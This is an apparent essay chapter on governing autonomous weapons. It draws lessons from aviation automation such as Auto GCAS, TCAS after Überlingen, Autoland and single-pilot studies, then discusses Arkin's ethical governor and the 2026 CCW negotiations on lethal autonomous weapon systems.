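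Investigators also check the calculations behind a certificate. Boeing had estimated that a main battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within days of each other in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of failures by then was at most 0.01. The American accident investigation board later asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers justify the assumptions and data in their safety assessments for new technology.

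Investigators can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and regulators can be slow to adopt them. The FAA says its 2024 rule addresses four of the board's recommendations, one from 2014, one from 2002 and two from 1999. The two from 1999, on rudder systems and jammed flight controls, took 25 years to reach the general design rules.

### Why the model fits war badly

Certification requires engineers to specify what the machine should do. They can define a safe landing by its speed, position and rate of descent, but they cannot easily write a testable requirement for a weapon to spare a surrendering soldier. Learning systems make this harder because their designers do not write the detailed rules the systems use to classify what they detect.

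The failure-rate target would also leave out many of a weapon's worst mistakes. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, so a sensor that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may not count as having failed. In the earlier invented example, a weapon searching 4 km² made 0.02 wrong engagements per mission. If each mission lasted half an hour, the rate would be 0.04 per hour, or 40 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet aviation's figure, an army would have to improve recognition enormously or keep the weapon away from anything it might mistake for a target. More reliable electronics would not be enough.

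Aviation's safety rules also assume a cooperative environment. The FAA's safety analysis covers lightning, ice and birds, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. In the eCFR text, the duty to help crews manage their errors does not cover malicious acts or violence, and EASA assumes a crew "acting in good faith". Aviation has separate security standards, but the probabilities in a safety assessment describe accidental failures. An enemy can deliberately create a common cause of failure. The low probability that a drone's two navigation channels fail together by chance does not protect it against a jammer that can disable both.

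Finally, everyone involved in a civil flight wants it to arrive. Airlines and manufacturers may compromise on safety to save money, but a crash harms them too, and rivals benefit from learning why it happened. In war, one side gains when the other's weapons fail, and a commander may accept a less reliable weapon because people could die during the wait for a better one. Publishing why a drone attacked a bus might prevent another such attack, but it might also show an enemy how to cause one. The convention's rules are for civil aircraft, so armed forces certify their own aircraft and, subject to national law, decide how much to reveal about their accidents.

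## The case for giving the machine the last word

Aviation provides good evidence that giving a machine priority over a person can save lives, for example when a pilot is unconscious or a controller is busy with another aircraft. Most proposals for controlling weapons assume instead that everyone is safer when a person can decide, intervene or refuse.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

*Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, describes a student pilot who turned his F-16 so hard on a training flight that the blood drained from his brain and he passed out. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

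The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control of a jet to keep it from hitting the ground. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is close, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then hands back control once the jet is clear. NASA, which helped develop the system, describes the pilot's controls as locked during the recovery, but according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, pilots can override the system.

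The system must first avoid endangering the jet or the pilot, then avoid interfering with the pilot's flying, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon distrust a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near. Many resisted it at first because they feared nuisance alerts and did not want to give up control. According to an account from the Service to America Medals, the first life saved, a few weeks after installation, changed a lot of minds.

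By April 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, so the total is 16 pilots if both lists cover the same jets. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Sources also disagree somewhat about what counts as a save. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases. In one of the others, the pilot heard the warning and recovered the jet himself, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*.

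Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*:

3 ÷ 1,670 ≈ 0.0018, or about one in 560

This is far weaker evidence than civil aviation requires to show that a catastrophic failure is unlikely enough. But the system acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain, so even a machine that failed one time in 100 would be much better than an unconscious pilot.

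### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

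The German accident investigators reconstructed the last 43 seconds in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS instruction is to climb | TCAS instruction is to descend, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order and places the other aircraft on the right, though it is on the left | |
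| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instruction is to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instruction is to climb faster; crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A Tupolev copilot with no official role on that flight had twice pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

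The controller had less information than the machines. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he had been attending to a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. TCAS did not transmit its instructions to him, so he could not have known that his order contradicted one of them.

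The crew's rules were also confusing. Their airline's manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), American rules already put TCAS first, while ICAO's did not specify which took priority. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS.

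The BFU found that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If the Boeing's captain had ignored his TCAS instruction and stayed level, the Tupolev would probably also have passed safely, about 1,100 feet below. A system that coordinates two aircraft is most dangerous when only one crew follows it, so letting each crew decide whether to trust it defeats its purpose.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO adopted the priority rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller, but the pilot still flies the aircraft and has a narrow right to refuse. For example, a pilot may refuse to descend into a mountain, but may not follow the controller's instruction just because it seems more sensible.

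### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, can start when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, and lands and stops the aircraft.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen landed itself near Denver. Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* reported that the pilot had been incapacitated. The FAA mentioned only lost communication with controllers and the system's activation, and two pilots and no passengers were aboard, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

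Later accounts contradict the report of incapacitation. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Both pilots were conscious, put on oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system engaged because the flying conditions were complex. In *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, Thurber (2025) quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment".

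The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside a test, but two people could have taken over, so it isn't the strongest case for the system. One landing also can't establish a failure rate. Still, a passenger who can't fly has little to lose by pressing the button.

### Airliners with one pilot

Airlines need extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. A more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

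Manufacturers argue that automation already handles most tasks in cruise, and that better cockpit systems, new procedures and training can make up for the absence of a second pilot. They would let a pilot start flying alone only when the autopilot is engaged, there are no significant faults and no bad weather is expected. Pilots in Europe can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. EASA cited potential safety and efficiency gains, along with the industry's needs, as reasons to study smaller crews.

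The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the proposals would remove a highly qualified safety professional from the cockpit. It also argues that putting economic gains first has tended to harm safety. Unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but their objection still needs an answer on its merits, because a second pilot does catch errors and notice when a colleague is ill.

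EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed European pilots. They then used an A320 simulator to test sleepiness and boredom, and an A350 simulator to test normal flight and equipment failures. The solo periods in the proposed operation lasted 150 minutes, including time for the sleeping pilot to wake and be briefed.

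In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot may not help immediately, since earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair performance for up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no such effect, and crews who had interrupted a rest period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

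A machine would also have to detect that the lone pilot was ill. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A camera might detect closed eyes, but a colleague can also notice sweating or illogical actions and ask what is wrong. A lone pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time, so software that checks for strange inputs would often have nothing to analyse.

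The second pilot's hardest function to replace may be offering a second opinion. In one simulated failure, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. An emergency landing system could reduce the danger if a pilot collapsed, but it would not help with a conscious pilot who is confidently wrong unless it had the authority to overrule him. That authority would be hard to justify for a decision with several defensible answers, such as where to divert.

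Rutten and colleagues conclude that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Manufacturers did not share details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well the systems would work. Their conclusion does not show that eMCO would cause more crashes. They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators allowed longer duty periods, which weakens the argument for accepting any extra risk.

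EASA paused its work towards authorising single-pilot airliners, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). The article called the pause temporary and expected Airbus to continue its research. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that the pilots' federation IFALPA welcomed the findings but called them "not a final verdict". EASA does not appear to have restarted the work, and in 2026 European airliners still need two pilots.

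### When machine priority is defensible

Auto GCAS has four features that make its authority easy to defend:

- Its task is narrow enough for engineers to specify when it should act.
- One outcome is plainly right, because no pilot wants to fly an undamaged jet into a hill.
- Testers have measured how reliably it works.
- It acts when the pilot can no longer do so in time.

TCAS has most of these features. Pilots can still act, but neither they nor the controller can reliably coordinate two aircraft within seconds. The decisions a lone pilot makes in cruise lack several of these features, because they deal with problems as varied as illness and weather and often leave time to think.

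The harm a false alarm can do matters too. If Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily, the pilot usually loses a few seconds of a mission. A weapon that fires unnecessarily may kill people, so it needs much better evidence that its target is real.

### Missiles that arrive too fast

Missile defence is the strongest military case, especially when several missiles arrive together. If an operator needed five seconds to approve each shot, approving shots at four missiles would take at least 20 seconds, and a ship might have only 17.

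The danger is that the incoming object may be an aircraft and not a missile, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Whether automatic fire saves lives depends partly on how often real attacks happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic mode saves 12 sailors in each missile attack and that a wrong shot kills 150 people in an airliner. If attacks come once every 1,000 hours, automatic mode saves more lives than it costs as long as the rate of wrong shots stays below:

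12 ÷ (1,000 × 150) = 0.00008 per hour, or one every 12,500 hours

If attacks come only once every million hours, the limit falls to one wrong shot every 12.5 million hours. The same gun and software could therefore be worth leaving in automatic mode during a battle but far too dangerous near a busy airport in peacetime.

The calculation gives a sailor's life and a passenger's life equal weight, although the law gives civilians more protection. It still shows why a person should decide when to turn on automatic mode, even if nobody can approve each shot once it is on. The crew can also keep the gun pointed away from air routes and set it to ignore anything too slow to be a missile.

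### Arkin's robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for a suspicious person to shoot first. It feels no anger over a dead friend, and it would be unlikely to explain away contrary evidence under stress, as Arkin thought the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

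Arkin's case starts from how badly people behave. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Arkin expected robots to do better than this, though not to be perfect.

His proposed design included an "ethical governor", software that would block an attack unless the orders required it and no legal rule forbade it. He and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation. One scenario was based on an event in 2006, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral but held fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The software could follow that rule once it had the right information, but a simulation cannot show whether a weapon would recognise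 a funeral or a surrendering soldier through smoke and under fire.

Many of the benefits Arkin describes do not require autonomy. An operator controlling a robot from a distant base is not in danger either, and can wait until the robot is fired on before shooting back. Remote operators may still feel anger or boredom, but they could work with software that warns them about protected places or blocks some attacks. Arkin's governor is a better argument for giving machines a veto over firing than for giving them the authority to fire.

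Some atrocities result from orders rather than panic. A soldier may refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but an army that wanted them dead could leave the rule against killing prisoners out of its robots' software.

To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to put soldiers and machines through the same realistic encounters involving civilians, wounded fighters and people trying to surrender. They would have to count both wrongful attacks and failures to stop a real attacker, since a robot could avoid every wrongful attack by never firing. An opposing team would also have to try to fool the machines.

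Such a trial would need around 3,000 independent encounters without a wrongful shot to show with about 95% confidence that a robot wrongly shoots at fewer than one in 1,000 protected people. Testers would also need the soldiers' error rate in the same encounters. The Air Force physician Pete Mapes had a similar problem when he reviewed Auto GCAS in 2003. The accident study he received listed crashes but not hours flown, so he had to collect the hours before he could calculate rates. Counts of war crimes can't be turned into rates either, because nobody records how often soldiers were tempted to shoot and did not.

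No army appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Tests of how well software recognises vehicles in pictures are no substitute, because they do not measure judgements about surrender or civilian harm. Arkin's claim is therefore a plausible hypothesis about future machines, but there is no public evidence that it is true of any existing weapon. He supported a moratorium until robots could meet the standard, but not a permanent ban.

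### Which targeting decisions qualify

The table applies the four features of Auto GCAS to different uses of weapons.

| Use | Narrow task | One plainly right outcome | Measured reliability | Person too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun under missile attack | Yes | Yes, if the object is a missile | Tested, but little is public | Often |
| Munition hunting air-defence radars | Fairly | Not if civilians are close by | Little is public | Usually not |
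| Weapon searching a wide area for vehicles | No | No | No public evidence | Rarely |
| Weapon that targets soldiers | No | No, since soldiers may surrender | No public evidence | Sometimes, at close range |

Only the ship's gun comes close to meeting all four conditions, and only while an attack is likely and friendly or civilian aircraft are absent. Even in that case, secrecy means outsiders have to trust the navy's own figures.

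The radar-hunting munition has a simpler task than a weapon that targets soldiers, but its operator usually has time to look at the target before the final dive. Jamming may prevent this by cutting the radio link. Unlike the student, who did not choose to faint, a commander who sends a munition into heavy jamming knows beforehand that nobody may be able to call it back. The loss of contact can be a reason to authorize the munition to finish a carefully limited attack, but it can equally be a reason not to launch.

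## What states agreed and disputed in Geneva

Air defence was also one of the hard cases in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they adopted their first detailed text on the subject. It defines the weapons, restates what the law prohibits and lists ways to keep the weapons under control. But the text is not legally binding, and in November states again put off deciding whether to write a treaty.

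### From 2013 to the rolling text

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, but by 2018 they disagreed over whether to negotiate a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) describes a session that 88 states attended. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, while France and Germany proposed a political declaration. By the campaign's account, a clear majority favoured a treaty, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any work towards one. The states could agree only to keep exploring options.

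In 2019 states adopted eleven guiding principles. These confirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. They set no limits on targets, area or time. In 2021, 40 countries wanted new law, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, merely acknowledged the 2019 principles that year. The conference also gave the expert group ten more days of talks.

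In 2023 the group received the more useful task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document, because the elements could go into either a binding protocol or a voluntary declaration. In 2024 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began circulating drafts known as the rolling text. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years.

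Support for negotiations grew as the text developed. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 make up 55% of the convention's 128 parties, which would be enough to start negotiations if the parties decided by majority vote.

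The text changed a lot in its last months. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September, the day before the session ended. Delegates were still negotiating on the final evening, so the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that keeps a meeting officially on its last day. The report's official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says it was adopted in the early hours of the 5th.

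### What counts as a LAWS

The draft of 18 December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes weapons and components "operating together" that can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, compares the two versions in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

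The American Phalanx is a good test of the wording because this ship's gun can fire at incoming missiles by itself, yet few people regard it as a killer robot. It has been in service since 1980 and checks without operator input whether it has hit its target, as Sari (2026) notes in a separate paper on target selection.

Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed for. That might have excluded the Phalanx, whose main purpose is to destroy missiles, which have nobody aboard. Before the report was adopted, the Chair read out an understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the definition, and that neither design purpose nor primary function matters, according to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript of the session. The Phalanx falls within the definition because it can also fire at a crewed aircraft and is therefore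 capable of killing. It still does when an officer stands beside it, ready to switch it off, because the gun can fire without the officer's help.

The reference to loss of life could have caused a similar problem, because a navy might have argued that its gun was not lethal as long as it shot only at missiles. The December draft addressed this by stating that a system still counts as a LAWS even when its user only damages objects or causes injuries. The Chair's understanding has much the same effect, since it includes any system with the capability whenever someone uses it.

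The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" is harder to assess. Sari argues that the old wording covered only components a weapon needs in order to work. A missile battery can fire without a weather station's forecasts, for example, so the station would not be part of the weapon. The new wording could cover looser networks in which a different sensor or computer contributes to each attack. Nobody could then say in advance exactly which equipment made up the weapon. If the Phalanx received data from a radar on another ship, a state might have to carry out a weapon review of that radar, even though it had never thought of it as part of a weapon. The Chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, with good reason, because the Chair's reading depends on a word that was removed.

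SIPRI pointed out that the rolling text's definition would not cover AI decision-support systems, which only advise people, of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. If a person approves each target, even after a very brief look, the weapon has not selected it by itself.

### A specific group of targets

Under the December draft, a weapon could still meet the definition even if an operator set its target parameters. By September, states had added an exclusion for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", which resembles the Pentagon's rule about a particular formation of tanks.

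If "all enemy tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, this exclusion would remove almost any weapon with a target profile from the definition. The Chair therefore recorded that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, such as a formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to attack.

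A crew that sets the Phalanx to fire at anything fast and approaching has chosen a class of targets, so the gun counts as a LAWS. If the crew instead picked out four incoming missiles and ordered the gun to destroy them, a government could argue that the exclusion applied. Paragraph 25 is slightly awkward because the exclusion depends on what people decide about a particular attack, while the rest of the definition depends on what the machine can do.

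The distinction between identifying a formation and naming a class of targets is still useful. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack. A commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objects must still check whether the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher or a civilian van. People who have identified a formation have done at least some of that checking, unlike those who have only named a class.

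No delegation objected when the Chair read out his understanding. That understanding is only part of the meeting's record, so it is less secure than treaty wording would be. Paragraph 25 is also provisional, because subparagraph C lets states change the definition later. Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The Phalanx remains lawful, but the other paragraphs apply to it.

### Control and human judgement

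The requirement for human control weakened well before the final session. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited states from using a lethal autonomous weapons system without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the December 2025 draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons complied with the law. The adopted report refers to "control and human judgement" instead.

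The new word order removes "human" from in front of "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows why several governments wanted this. Israel's delegate said the old phrase suggested that someone must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that armed forces also limit the equipment itself. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one on the understanding that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to apply to both nouns.

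The difference is considerable for the Phalanx, whose crew may have only seconds to react. Singapore's delegate used a similar air-defence example to oppose a proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The delegate said an operator could hardly intervene meaningfully in so short a time. Under the adopted wording, a navy can treat as control the gun's arc of fire and the speed below which it ignores an object. The captain then exercises human judgement by choosing those settings and turning on automatic mode.

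The ICRC would accept much of this. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A captain in open water with no civilian aircraft nearby could meet that requirement before the ship's gun fires.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" in the proposed text on control was more controversial. Canada supported including indirect control and said people might exercise control before or during an attack, depending on the situation. Bangladesh feared that human involvement could become remote or procedural. For example, an official who approved a gun's software two years before a battle would have exercised a kind of indirect control, but would have known nothing about the aircraft in the sky that day. Reordering the words does not settle how recent or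 specific a person's judgement must be.

Delegates also argued about the word "anticipated" in describing a weapon's effects. Singapore wanted to keep it because the law judges commanders on what they could expect. Canada suggested adding "reasonably". Either version would protect a captain whose gun malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen, but not one who ignored a ferry within range.

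### The measures for keeping control

The December draft listed five measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
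- Ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The Phalanx satisfies most of these easily because it is bolted to a ship, has a short range and can be switched off. Meeting them with a munition that searches a valley for hours takes far more careful planning.

Paragraph numbers changed during the final week as the Chair removed and rearranged text. The version that delegates debated early in the week had the general requirement for control and human judgement in paragraph 36 and the measures in paragraph 38. By Friday evening, paragraph 36 included measures and paragraph 36D dealt with mission parameters. Türkiye recorded its view that 36D allows a system to act on its own within parameters a person has already authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Under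 this reading, a drone could choose its own route around an enemy radar but could not switch from attacking tanks to attacking trucks.

The ICRC and Canada disagreed about how binding the measures were. The ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, and noted that they were already general and set no maximum area or running time. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list that states must follow in full. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Critics of this wording have the better case, because a commander who may choose among the measures could limit the area and leave the running time open.

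The ICRC wanted to restore both the restriction to objects that are military by nature and the limit on the number of engagements. The United States wanted more flexibility in how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

### What states cut

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the final text, and listed what was removed. The *Washington Post* report that IANS relayed gave a similar account and added human review of certain targets to the list of removals. The table compares these claims with the December draft and with what delegates said in the last week.

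| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of the four | All gone, according to Human Rights Watch, after entering the text in 2026 |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them, within the chain of command | Gone, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References gone, according to Human Rights Watch |
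| Manufacture and stockpiling | States refrain from making or acquiring LAWS that they cannot use lawfully | Gone from the draft of 3 September, to several states' regret |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; the Chair's account is broader |
| Human review of certain targets | No rule in those terms; a human assesses legal obligations | Gone, according to the *Washington Post* |

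The terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were in the text only briefly. During the final session, one delegation welcomed the "introduction" of all but reliability, which it did not mention, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September, Chile complained that explainability had been removed while the other three terms remained, and Peru praised the text for keeping those three, according to another United Nations transcript. The three must have disappeared in the last day and a half.

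The final report lost nothing from the December draft on these four points, and it kept part of their substance. The December draft required states to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, with testing and realistic simulations. The Chair later said that the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Traceability is harder to replace, because a captain may understand how the Phalanx normally behaves, but without a record of its data, investigators may be unable to find out why it fired at a friendly aircraft.

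The December draft referred to ethics and to design and development, so the removal of those references is a loss for supporters of a treaty. The text still includes some duties that apply before a weapon is used. Türkiye's statement shows that the near-final paragraph 37 covered legal reviews, and the Chair described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

Removing the rule on manufacture probably matters more than either. The December draft would have barred states from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not lawfully use, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. The remaining prohibitions concern use, so a state could build thousands of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, promise not to use them, and break that promise in a war. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, though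 the Philippines supported the Chair's decision.

Human Rights Watch may overstate the change in the applicable law. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair described a requirement to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the report a week later. That wording could cover any human rights obligations that continue to apply in war, as well as IHL. It would still be narrower than the December wording, which was not limited to armed conflict.

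The *Post*'s claim about human review is also hard to match to the December draft. The closest provision had a human assess legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The newspaper may have meant this provision or wording added later.

Many governments accepted the cuts to reach agreement. Norway's delegate called the draft of 3 September a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that further weakening would make it hard to support, but Norway did not block the final report. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations.

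### Türkiye's reservations

On the final evening, before accepting the text, Türkiye put its interpretation on record. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. In its view, the word "must" reflects obligations a state already has. Because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it does not accept that the report obliges it to carry out weapon reviews. It also insisted that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

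The report is weak evidence that states recognise a new duty of human control, because one government joined the consensus while openly denying that the text added anything. That government's statement does not decide what the report means for other states.

Like Türkiye, the ICRC regards control over a weapon's effects as part of existing law, but they disagree about what that law requires. If a Turkish drone struck a civilian lorry it had selected by itself, the ICRC could argue that existing law required tighter limits on the drone's search for targets, and Türkiye could reply that the report had changed nothing.

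### The vote in New York

States that want a treaty have a much stronger position in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons have been broad enough to attract many governments. Resolution 80/57, for example, reaffirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, but it also recognised that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances.

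In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC, in a statement reported by A News, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee's first resolution on the subject received 164 votes in 2023 but made a much weaker request, mainly for states' views. These votes are not binding and cannot force the CCW to open negotiations.

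### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The September report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

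Early on Saturday 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or have some other legal status. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, a Yeni Şafak article relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". It also reports that most countries favoured binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them.

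Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". She stressed that a binding treaty was still possible and urged states to write the strongest instrument they could. The Swiss president of the conference was also pleased that states had agreed to start developing an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. The mandates give this view some support, since the new one calls for an instrument, while the 2023 one called only for elements that might go into one.

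The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle criticised the lack of clear steps towards new rules. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

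Opponents of a treaty conceded little, as critics say. Any party can still block the text or insist that the instrument be voluntary. But the opponents have now accepted that there should be an instrument, which will make it harder for them to end the process with another list of principles. The outcome is a small advance on September, and it could easily come to nothing by 2028.

### A treaty outside the convention

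States that want binding rules could negotiate them without waiting for consensus in the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties outside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch suggested the same route for autonomous weapons after CCW states failed to reach consensus in 2021. States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, as they did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

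Such a treaty could be much stricter than the September report because it would not need Russian or American consent. Its supporters could restore the rule on manufacture, require the measures they now only recommend, and add a ban on targeting people. It might also influence countries that stayed out. Stern reported that campaigners hoped a group of willing states would agree first and then put pressure on the rest, as largely happened with anti-personnel mines.

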